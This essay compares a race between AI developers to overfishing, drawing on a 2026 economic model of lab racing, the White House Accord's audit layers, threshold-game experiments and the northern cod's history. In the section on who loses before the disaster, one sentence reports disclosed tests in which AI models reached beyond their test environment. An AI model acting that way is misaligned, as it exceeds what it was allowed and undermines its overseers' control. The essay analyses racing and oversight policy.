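The effect of fishing on a stock depends on the total catch, not on who takes it. Suppose five fleets each take 60 thousand tonnes a year from a stock that can sustain a catch of 250 thousand. Together they take 300 thousand, which is too much. If two of them halve their catch, the total falls to 240 thousand and the stock survives, even if the other three change nothing.

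The danger from AI may depend instead on the most capable system. Suppose three developers are at capability levels 9, 8 and 7, each advances by one level a year, and people lose control of any system that reaches level 10.

| Who stops | Years until a system reaches level 10 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 |
| The developers at 8 and 7 | 1 |
| The developer at 9 | 2 |
| The developers at 9 and 8 | 3 |
| All three | Never |

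If the leader alone stops, the disaster comes a year later, and if only the two behind it stop, they achieve nothing. In the fishery, two careful fleets made room for three careless ones by catching less, but no AI developer can make room for another by holding back.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Jack Hirshleifer illustrated it in the 1980s with an island where each resident builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast, so the island is only as protected as its lowest stretch. Similarly, one reckless developer can undo everyone else's restraint, but no developer can free-ride on that restraint. A fleet can hope to keep taking 60 thousand tonnes while others cut back, whereas a developer at level 9 gains no safety at level 10 from its rivals' caution. A developer that knows where the limit is and trusts the others to respect it therefore has a selfish reason to stop.

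The followers may also slow down when the leader does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The Chinese companies would have less valuable technology to steal and weaker American models whose output they could use to train their own (distillation). In the example, this would delay the developer at level 8, but it could still reach level 10 by itself.

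The most capable system is also probably not the only one that matters. If three developers have systems of similar capability, each could lose control of its own. Suppose each has a 37 percent chance of losing control, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.63³, or 75 percent. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.63², or 60 percent. Each developer then adds to the danger, much as each boat adds to the total catch, and restraint by any of them helps. The critics are right about a race with one clear leader, but their argument is much weaker when the race is close.

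### Who loses before the disaster

Overfishing hurts other boats from the start. If a boat's catch is proportional to the stock, and its rivals fish the stock down from 500,000 tonnes to 300,000, the boat catches 40 percent less for the same work. A better AI system can have the opposite effect, because other businesses use it and other developers learn from it. The forum post about the fishing pond concedes this point.

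A better model may benefit the public, but it often doesn't benefit competing developers, who can lose customers to the company that released it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that each firm's profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Outsiders have also suffered some harm. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment.

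Where the difference holds, it makes racing more dangerous. Newfoundland's inshore fishers challenged the government's figures early because their own catches were falling. If AI gives most people better services every year until the critical point, they have less reason to raise the alarm, and racing could have fewer opponents than overfishing does.

### Fish and first place

A fishing fleet doesn't mind another fleet landing more fish as long as plenty are left, but an AI developer wants to be ahead of its rivals. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose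 "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI leaders increasingly agree that they may soon need to slow down, but no company can risk doing so alone.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* explains why a prize might make cooperation harder than it is in a fishery. The post ranks the outcomes for one of two players from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

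| Outcome | Fishing, short term | Fishing, long term | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| You race, the other holds back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back, the other races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the short term, each of two fishing fleets does best by overfishing, whatever the other does. But over time, overfishing shrinks the stock and with it the reward for cheating, until each fleet would rather hold back if the other does. The author thinks this change won't happen with AGI, because using AI doesn't deplete it, the first to build AGI may win permanently, and outsiders can't easily see a developer's lead or its safety failures.

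The post makes fisheries look more self-correcting than they are. It says everyone can see a fishery collapsing, but the managers of the northern cod did not see it in time, and ICNAF's yearly meetings did not save the stock. The post is partly comparing an idealised fishery with a pessimistic picture of the AI race.

The post also gives the best objection to its own argument, which is that a developer wins the prize only if it keeps control of what it builds. The ranks don't show how likely that must be for racing to make sense, so suppose that winning the race is worth 4 to a developer, holding back together is worth 3, and losing control is worth nothing. A developer whose rival is holding back should then race only if it thinks the chance of losing control is below 25 percent. Developers may race because they want the prize or because they think the danger is small, and it is hard to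 tell which from their behaviour.

### Measuring the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of the race is due to the prize. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three AI companies, or labs, during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for research that makes its models more capable. More of this research shortens the takeoff, but in the main version of the model it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the value of all three labs.

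Two forces make the labs go faster than would be best for them as a group. The first is the contest for a commercial prize worth half the industry's value at the end of the takeoff. The labs share the other half equally. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

Gan calls the second force the hazard externality, and it is the part of the model that resembles a commons. A catastrophe at one lab ruins all three, but each lab considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go, so it ignores two thirds of the damage.

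Each lab has to decide how much safer a month's delay must make the takeoff to be worth accepting. Gan measures this by the cumulative hazard, meaning the hazard added up over the whole takeoff. The required reduction per month is:

under a common rule: r

for a racing lab: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the rate at which labs discount future profits (0.25 percent a month), N is the number of labs (3), κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab, the labs would accept a month's delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab would demand a cut of about 0.083, 33 times as large. The contest accounts for 0.075 of that 0.083.

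| What drives the labs | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

A common rule would therefore cut the risk by 69 percentage points, but it would nearly stop capability research and make the takeoff last almost six years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by only a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

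The share of the gap that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which force the calculation removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the damage weighs its gains from speed, including the prize, three times as heavily relative to the damage. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap.

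### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not a forecast. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the three companies come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain and gives the figures "for the sake of example". Gan assumes the size of the prize and the 50 percent research share, then sets κ so that the labs choose that share.

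The model therefore attributes to the contest any speed that its other parts can't explain. If real labs race because they think the danger is small, or because their founders want to make scientific history, the model will still attribute their speed to the prize. It can show how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race at that speed, but not whether the contest is that strong.

The result also changes if the race is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average. The hazard externality, the part that resembles a commons, explains more than half. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough, without any contest, to make labs race at least as fast as Gan assumes.

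Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. A full-speed takeoff is probably riskier than the futures those researchers had in mind, so these figures may understate the danger of a race. But critics who say the prize matters most can draw support from Gan only if they also think the race is very dangerous.

In Gan's model, the danger rises smoothly with capability and the labs know how large it is, so there is no hidden collapse point. The model can therefore help explain why rivals race, but not whether they would stop at a threshold if they could find it.

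### One lab's restraint and the White House Accord

If one of Gan's three labs slows to the common-rule pace by itself, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

That result depends on Gan's decision to add up the hazards from all the labs. If only the most capable system mattered, one lab's restraint would achieve nothing in a race between three equally advanced labs unless its rivals also slowed down.

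Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) As Mascellino describes it, the accord has four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended
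- an internal team that tests those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the rest

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December.

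The accord doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. It could still reduce the risk by making labs work harder on safety, but the labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power it uses for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent.

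The accord resembles ICNAF's rules on net mesh size, which put no limit on the catch and did not maintain the stocks. The comparison may be too harsh on the accord, because an audit could find something alarming enough for a board to halt a project. Gan doesn't model that possibility, and says the model can't show how well the checks would work.

Fishing quotas usually avoid antitrust problems because governments set them, but competing AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's response, which implies that the companies want to keep out new competitors.

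In the model, the contest would also disappear if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, because no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would speed up all three labs together, so a lab would weigh its share of the whole danger against its share of the whole benefit. In theory, the labs would then slow to the common-rule pace. Open access ruins a fish stock because it lets everyone take from it, but open research could remove the reason to race, so this is the clearest case in which a lesson from fishing would mislead AI policy.

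It is also idealised. Gan notes that labs publish late and keep some research private, which would bring back part of the contest, and that foreign rivals could use whatever the labs did publish. The model also leaves out the risk of people misusing the published methods.

### What a pause achieves

When fishing stops, the remaining fish breed and the stock can recover, although this may take a long time. A pause in AI development makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time to learn how to control it.

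In Gan's figures, the cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the labs pause capability research for a year at the start of the takeoff but continue their safety research, what they learn multiplies the later hazard by 0.36, reducing it to 0.49. Their existing systems add about 0.02 during the pause, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research stopped as well, the later hazard would not fall, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 76 percent, slightly higher than without a pause.

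The size of the benefit is also an assumption, because Gan chose the speed of safety learning to match the 40 percent in the AI Futures Project's example. The calculation further assumes that the labs get no new computing power during the pause, although elsewhere in the model computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. If that growth continued during a year's pause, a lab would return with four times as much computing power and finish the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay the end by only about five months.

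This makes a useful pause harder to design than a fishing ban. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce a simple pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, but that would leave none for safety research. The group regards this rule as a stopgap and proposes a longer-term one under which companies would use, for example, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety.

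A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would require companies to publish the results of their safety work, along with most of the code. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be giving its capability results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

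The best time to act also differs. When a fish stock is falling under a fixed quota, managers do best to act early, because each year's delay leaves fewer fish to breed. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown in AI development is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the risk of going too fast is higher and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Developers would also be closest to the prize at that point.

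Of the four differences, this one matters most in practice. A government that ordered AI companies to stop would have to make sure safety research continued and do something about the chips that piled up in the meantime.

### Racing for shares of the catch

Defenders of the comparison reply that fishing fleets also compete for prizes. When a government limits the total catch but not each boat's share, crews race to catch as much as they can before the fleet reaches the limit. By the early 1990s, this race had shortened the main halibut season off Alaska to two or three days a year. In 1995 the US government gave each boat owner a share of the quota, and the season lengthened to about eight months.

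Fleets may also race for future quotas, because governments often divide quotas according to past catches. Suppose the five fleets in the earlier example expect this, and one raises its catch from 60 to 80 thousand tonnes. It now takes 25 percent of the total instead of 20. If the governments later set a quota of 250 thousand tonnes, that fleet gets 62.5 thousand a year instead of 50 thousand. The fleet therefore has a reason to overfish even if it knows everyone will soon have to cut back. The mackerel governments, who agree on the need for a limit but not on how to share it, have a similar reason to keep their catches high.

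This is a good answer to the claim that fleets want only fish, but the prizes still differ in kind. A fleet that loses the contest for shares gets a smaller quota and can go on fishing, whereas AI developers fear that a rival with a decisive lead could shut them out for good. A quota is also easier to divide in advance than a technological lead, so the remedy that ended the halibut race has no obvious equivalent in AI.

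Defenders of the comparison have a stronger argument in the shared danger, which doesn't depend on the prize. In Gan's main scenario, labs with nothing to win by being first would still run a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, about twice the 5.8 percent under a common rule, because each would ignore the damage to the others. The comparison with a commons may even be too generous to the labs. Gan's common rule counts only the labs' own losses, so a rule that also counted everyone else's would presumably allow less risk.

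## Experiments on whether knowing the threshold brings restraint

In theory, selfish players of Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold game hold back only if they know where the danger begins. Real people are not entirely selfish, so whether rivals can stop in time depends partly on how far people depart from the theory. Several teams have tested this by paying volunteers to play. Most groups failed to avoid the danger when the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, although they came closer when they played over many rounds. Knowing the threshold helped groups a great deal but did not always prevent failure.

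### Games with a single decision

Barrett and Dannenberg tested their game on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, with ten groups of ten playing each of four versions. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these figures, but they were not binding. Where the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a volunteer spun a computerised wheel at the end to determine it.

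| What the players did not know | Groups sure to avoid disaster | Average proposal (units) | Average total pledged | Average total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold did great harm, because the groups gave only about half of the 150 units needed for an even chance of avoiding disaster. Of the ten groups that knew the loss but not the threshold, only one gave more than 100 units. It gave 107, which still left a 93 percent chance of disaster.

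The players were still more generous than the theory predicts. When only the threshold was uncertain, 36 percent gave exactly ten units, the most each could give cheaply, and 30 percent gave nothing. If AI developers behaved like this, many would test their models before release and guard them against theft, but few would delay a more capable model.

Two groups failed despite knowing the threshold, in each case because one member gave far less than pledged.

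The theory also predicts that, with these payoffs, the range must be narrower than about 16 units for cooperation to survive. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five versions of the game, again with ten groups of ten students per version.

| Possible thresholds (units) | Width of range | Groups sure to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
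|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed abruptly where the theory predicted. With a range of 10 units, even the six groups that fell short of 155 had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping disaster. With a range of 20, every group met disaster. This strongly supports the theory, but probably only 30 of the 50 groups are new. The results for the narrowest and widest versions match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups.

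### Ten rounds and unknown odds

Real rivals face repeated choices, so to come closer to this, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, had 180 students play a ten-round game in 30 groups of six. Each player started with 40 euros and could give 0, 2 or 4 euros per round. If the group's total contributions were below the threshold at the end, everyone lost 90 percent of the money they had left.

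Ten groups knew that the threshold was 120 euros. Another ten knew only that it was equally likely to be any multiple of 20 from 0 to 240. The last ten did not know the odds. For them, a student who did not know the task's purpose had secretly divided 52 balls among the possible thresholds, and a volunteer drew one ball at the end to set the threshold.

| What the players knew | Average total given (euros) | Lowest and highest group | Groups that gave at least 120 |
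|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 121 | 120 and 126 | 10 of 10 |
| The odds | 101 | 58 and 122 | 2 of 10 |
| Only the range | 83 | 26 and 118 | 0 of 10 |

The result in the middle row came mostly from uncertainty making safety too expensive, not from a failure to cooperate. The players were spending the same money they were trying to protect, so beyond a certain point a higher chance of keeping it was not worth the price. With known odds, the best total for the group was 100 euros, which gave a 46 percent chance of avoiding the loss. The groups gave almost exactly that on average, while selfish players would have given 40 at most.

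Groups that did not know the odds gave less and varied more. Their results depended heavily on the first round, in which the group that ended with 118 euros gave 14 and the group that ended with 26 gave 6. Afterwards, 40 percent of these players said they had given less than they planned because others gave little, compared with 25 percent of those who knew the odds and 3 percent of those who knew the threshold. Real rivals rarely know the odds either, so this version is probably the closest of the three to a fishery or an AI race.

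### Warnings halfway through

Rivals might learn more about a threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this kind of early warning helps. They had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play almost the same game in groups of six, with ten groups in each version. In two versions, the players began with a range of 0 to 240 dollars for the threshold and received a narrower range, without advance notice, at the start of round six.

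| Possible thresholds in rounds six to ten (dollars) | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 120, known from the start | 119 | 90% |
| 0 to 240, no warning | 101 | 42% |
| 84 to 156, after a warning | 109 | 38% |
| 108 to 132, after a warning | 124 | 61% |

Groups given the precise warning gave clearly more in the second half of the game than groups with no warning. The vaguer warning had no clear effect on how much people gave.

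The chances of avoiding disaster are harder to compare, because the same contribution gives a different chance when the range is narrower. A group that gives 100 dollars has a 42 percent chance if the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars, a 22 percent chance if the range is 84 to 156, and no chance if it is 108 to 132. The rise from 42 to 61 percent therefore understates how much people responded. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could also be luck, since ten groups per version are too few to establish a difference of that size.

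Even among the groups with the precise warning, most aimed for about 120 dollars, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster. Giving 132 dollars would have removed the risk and cost each player only 2 dollars more, but just two of the ten groups gave that much.

### When the danger turns out to be closer

A warning may also bring worse news than expected. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), the same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, reported a larger experiment with 750 adults recruited online. They played in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six versions of the game. Each player had 40 tokens worth 50 pence each, and the rules were otherwise similar.

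| What the players knew about the threshold (tokens) | Groups that gave at least 100 | Groups that gave at least 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 100% | Not relevant |
| 50 to 150 throughout | 80% | Not relevant |
| 150 throughout | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 throughout | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

The warnings made people give more, but most groups still missed the new threshold, partly because they had too little time left. A group that had given 50 tokens by the end of round five, on course for the old target of 100, could reach 150 only if all five players gave the maximum in every remaining round. The warned groups still did about as well as groups that had faced the high, uncertain threshold from the start.

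Only 64 percent of the groups that knew from the beginning that they needed 150 tokens succeeded, which may be the more important result. All 25 groups with a known threshold of 100 succeeded. The payoffs suggest why the higher threshold was harder to reach. A player who gives an equal share of the 150 tokens keeps 10 if the group succeeds and 1 if it fails, while a player who gives nothing keeps 4 if the group fails. In a simplified version where each player chooses once between giving a full share and giving nothing, and the group needs every share, giving is worthwhile only if the player sees at least a one-in-three chance that the others will all give theirs. When the threshold is 100, a one-in-nine chance is enough.

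This limits how much a better measurement of danger could achieve by itself. If stopping in time would mean giving up most of what an AI developer hopes to gain, the developer may not stop even if it knows the threshold, because it doubts that its rivals will stop.

In this experiment, groups that knew only that the low threshold lay between 50 and 150 gave about as much as groups that knew it was 100. This differs from the earlier results, probably because the range was narrower than in the previous ten-round games and contributing enough to be safe was still worthwhile.

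### Why people promise more than they give

In the one-decision games, players who did not know the threshold proposed higher totals than players who did, but gave half as much. They proposed 166 units on average, although only a total of 200 would have made them safe. Together they pledged 158 but gave 77, and 82 percent of them gave less than they had pledged.

When everyone knows the threshold, players pledge what they plan to give. A player who breaks a pledge will probably bring on the disaster and share in the loss, so the others have good reason to believe it. In questionnaires after the game, players who knew the threshold put more weight on trust and fairness. When the threshold is uncertain, players use pledges to get others to give. A high pledge costs nothing and may encourage the others, but the player who made it still does better by holding back. Some players who exaggerated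 kept their proposals below 200 because they thought a lower figure would sound more believable.

The gap between pledges and contributions grows with uncertainty, as the falling share of kept pledges in the 2014 experiment shows. Playing repeated rounds narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In the ten-round game with unknown odds, groups first proposed 123 euros on average and gave 83. Their first-round contributions predicted what they gave later (correlation 0.78) far better than their proposals did (0.24).

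The timing of pledges also mattered in the 2026 experiment. Pledges made before round one gave the other players little information, but those made before round six, after five rounds of real contributions, were a fairly good guide in most versions.

For AI, this strengthens the case for judging executives who call for pacing by what their companies give up. A small, visible sacrifice made early, such as delaying one model while outsiders verify the delay, should persuade rivals more than an ambitious joint target.

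### Harvesting a stock that can suddenly stop growing

People often do better in experiments where they harvest a shared resource. Lindahl, Crépin and Schill gave 41 small groups of students in Stockholm a stock of 50 units to harvest for money. In 20 groups, growth dropped from 7 units a round to 1 if the stock fell below 20 units, and did not recover until the stock was back at 25. In the other 21 groups, growth changed gradually. The players could talk, kept their individual harvests secret, learned the new size of the stock after every round, and did not know when the game would end, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning disasters into success* (2016).

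Groups facing the sudden drop overused the stock less often and earned more. They also reached agreements more readily, apparently because the danger prompted them to talk. Even among groups that kept to their agreements throughout, those with the threshold earned about 86 percent of the possible maximum, while those without it earned less than 70 percent.

*Collective Action and the Risk of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* (2015), by the same researchers, describes a later experiment in which crossing the threshold had a 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent chance of cutting growth. These odds made no clear difference to how often groups overused the stock. However, groups that thought a drop in growth likely or certain were more inclined to agree on a plan at the start, and groups with an early plan were less likely to overuse the stock.

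Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, ran a similar game with 256 people who fish for a living on the Caribbean coast of Colombia. The fishers played in 64 groups of four, with 16 groups in each version, and earned money for every fish they caught in the game. After six ordinary rounds, some groups learned that a climate event had slowed the stock's growth whenever it fell below 28 fish. Other groups learned that such an event had a 50 percent chance of occurring in any round, and others that the chance was somewhere between 10 and 90 percent.

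People facing any of the three kinds of danger took fewer fish than a comparison group did, and cooperation did not break down. Schill and Rocha (2020) had already analysed the same experiment group by group and concluded that uncertainty could help protect a shared stock. Rocha and colleagues go further, writing that their central result contradicts earlier predictions and that telling people about possible thresholds matters more than finding out exactly where those thresholds are.

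The experiment doesn't support that last conclusion, because all the groups that faced the danger knew it began at 28 fish but not whether the drop would happen. That doubt is closer to uncertainty about the size of the loss, which did no harm in Barrett and Dannenberg's game either. The results of the two sets of experiments largely agree that people can cope with doubt about whether a danger is real, or how bad it is, if they know where it would begin.

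*Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) points out that real resource users seldom have such exact knowledge. Players who heard the stock's exact size after every round could also see how close they were to the threshold. The managers of the northern cod had misleading catch rates instead, and they didn't know where the threshold was.

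Talk probably helped too. Players of the threshold games could exchange only numbers, but the students in Stockholm and the fishers in Colombia could argue, explain the rules to each other and agree on quotas. In Colombia, people whose groups made agreements in more rounds took a smaller share of the stock. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that results in another game improved when players could express feelings and expectations, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication had no effect on the committed free riders, but it kept the more willing players contributing when the group had fallen behind.

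The benefit of repeated play is harder to isolate. With a range of 100 to 200, only one of ten groups gave more than 100 units in the one-decision game, whereas nearly all the groups in the ten-round game of 2026 gave at least 100 tokens. But the payoffs also differed. In the researchers' model, even selfish players would give 107 tokens in the ten-round game but nothing in the one-decision game. Some of the apparent effect of repetition therefore comes from payoffs that made giving more worthwhile.

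### From students to fleets, states and AI developers

Similar results from other groups weaken the objection that students playing for small sums (about 15 euros on average in the ten-round game at Magdeburg) are nothing like governments. Online adults with an average age of 40 also did worse when a demanding threshold was uncertain, and fishers with real livelihoods at stake behaved much as one would expect from the student experiments. In theory, larger stakes should, if anything, make restraint easier.

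The stronger objection is that players in these games all have the same wealth, face the same loss and need to make the same sacrifice, so there is an obvious fair share. The governments that fish mackerel have not agreed on fair shares and have overfished the stock for years. The players also have no voters or investors to answer to, and they gain nothing by ending up ahead of the others. An AI developer that holds back may lose its lead as well as money, so the experiments probably overstate how much restraint to expect from AI developers.

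The experiments may underestimate restraint because they give players no way to punish one another. Fishing states can close ports, refuse fuel or set a quota to zero by default, and governments could make similar threats over AI.

Negotiations over fishing quotas are the real case most similar to the experiments. The parties meet every year, their contributions can be counted, and the danger depends roughly on the total. States deciding on AI limits are less similar, because they would find compliance hard to observe. Companies are even less so if one leader's system determines the danger, since in the games the danger depends on everyone's combined restraint. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a wide range of possible thresholds makes restraint harder, but poor evidence about how often real rivals would fail.

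### A measurement precise enough to matter

A measurement of AI danger would narrow the range enough only if each developer could see that it gains more from each extra bit of restraint than it gives up. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that scientists may need to locate a climate threshold to within somewhere between 10 and 30 percent. But no single percentage fits all the experiments. In the one-decision game, every group facing a range of about 7 percent either side of the middle ended in disaster, while groups facing 10 percent either side did fairly well over ten rounds with different payoffs. The measurement can also be less precise if developers take the danger more seriously.

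The cod fishery shows how demanding this is. The upper end of Harris's range for the sustainable catch, 300,000 to 600,000 tonnes a year, is twice the lower end, as it is in the range of 100 to 200 units with which nearly every group in Magdeburg failed.

For AI, nobody has established a range for the threshold, and the usual tests can supply only its lower end. A test that finds today's model safe indicates that the threshold is higher but not how much higher, so a developer can pass one test after another without learning when to stop. A useful result would also give an upper bound, such as evidence that developers will probably lose control of any system trained by present methods with more than a certain amount of computing power. The bound would have to use a quantity that developers control and others can check. It would also have to arrive while there was still time to act, unlike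 the warnings that left players needing the maximum contribution in every remaining round. Since people tend to aim for the middle of a range, whoever published it would do well to recommend a limit at the cautious end.

Rivals must then believe the measurement. The players in these experiments all got the same information from a neutral experimenter, and each could assume that the others accepted it. A company that measured the danger of its own models would not be a neutral source. Its competitors might suspect it of wanting to slow them down, and a foreign government might dismiss the finding as propaganda.

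Each rival also has to believe that the others accept the measurement. In the simplified choice with a threshold of 150 tokens, a player needed at least a one-in-three chance that all four others would do their part. If the four decide independently, the player must be about 76 percent sure of each. A measurement that every developer privately accepts could still fail to bring restraint if each is only 70 percent sure of every other, because the chance that all four others do their part is then 24 percent. Outside scientists appointed jointly by several governments would be more likely to persuade everyone at once than any one company reporting alone.

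If such precision isn't possible, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that don't depend on the threshold. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which gave governments a reason to join even if they didn't know how much damage the ozone layer could take.

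## What the cod since 1992 show about fixed thresholds and permanent loss

The northern cod stock stayed very small for about twenty years after the closure and then partly recovered. Meanwhile, Canada's fisheries department cut the limit reference point, its official line for serious harm, by more than half. This history does not fit very well with the fixed threshold and permanent loss that people tend to picture when they compare AI racing with a fishery collapse. Most of the experiments made the same assumptions: the threshold stayed in one place, and a group that missed it had no second chance.

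### The stock after the closure

The spawning stock kept shrinking for three years after Canada closed the fishery. Most fishing had stopped, so something else was apparently killing the cod. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the natural mortality rate among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At a rate of 2.5, 92 percent of the fish die within a year, even without fishing.

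Since 1995 the rate has averaged 0.47, which is enough to kill more than a third of the adult cod each year and is more than twice what the government's 1992 forecast assumed. In 2012, after twenty years of closure, the spawning stock was only 15 percent of the limit reference point, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (NAFO Divs. 2J3KL) cod stock update* (2015). The stock grew until 2016, stalled for several years, and was growing quickly again by 2025.

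Collapsed cod stocks often recover slowly or not at all. *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery* (Sguotti, Otto and colleagues, 2019) examined 19 collapsed stocks around the North Atlantic. Two had fully recovered, six were recovering and eleven were still depleted.

### Why the cod took so long to recover

Depensation is the explanation that matters most for the comparison with AI, because it would mean that the stock had crossed a real threshold in the sea. Biologists look for it by comparing the number of young fish with the weight of the spawners that produced them. One of their standard curves is:

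R = Rmax / (1 + (H/S)^c)

R is the number of young, S is the spawning stock, Rmax is the most young the stock can produce, and H is the spawning stock that produces half that many. The exponent c determines how the number of young per tonne of spawners changes as the stock shrinks. If a stock falls from H to a tenth of H and c is 1, each tonne of spawners produces 82 percent more young than before, which helps the stock recover. If c is 2, each tonne produces 80 percent fewer.

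In *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022) fitted this curve and three others to records from 1959 to 2017 of the cod off southern Newfoundland (management area 3Ps). The curves that allowed for depensation fitted much better than those that did not, and gave estimates of the threshold from 86,000 to 90,000 tonnes of spawners. When they halved the upper bounds they had assumed for the curves, the estimates dropped to between 62,000 and 65,000 tonnes. The evidence that these cod have a threshold is strong, but estimates of where it lies depend partly on the assumptions.

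Northern cod seem to be different. In an October 2023 review described in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024), scientists tried the same curve on this stock. They found little sign of depensation and no clear stock size below which the cod bred less successfully. The stock also grew from its 1995 low, whereas severe depensation would have kept it shrinking.

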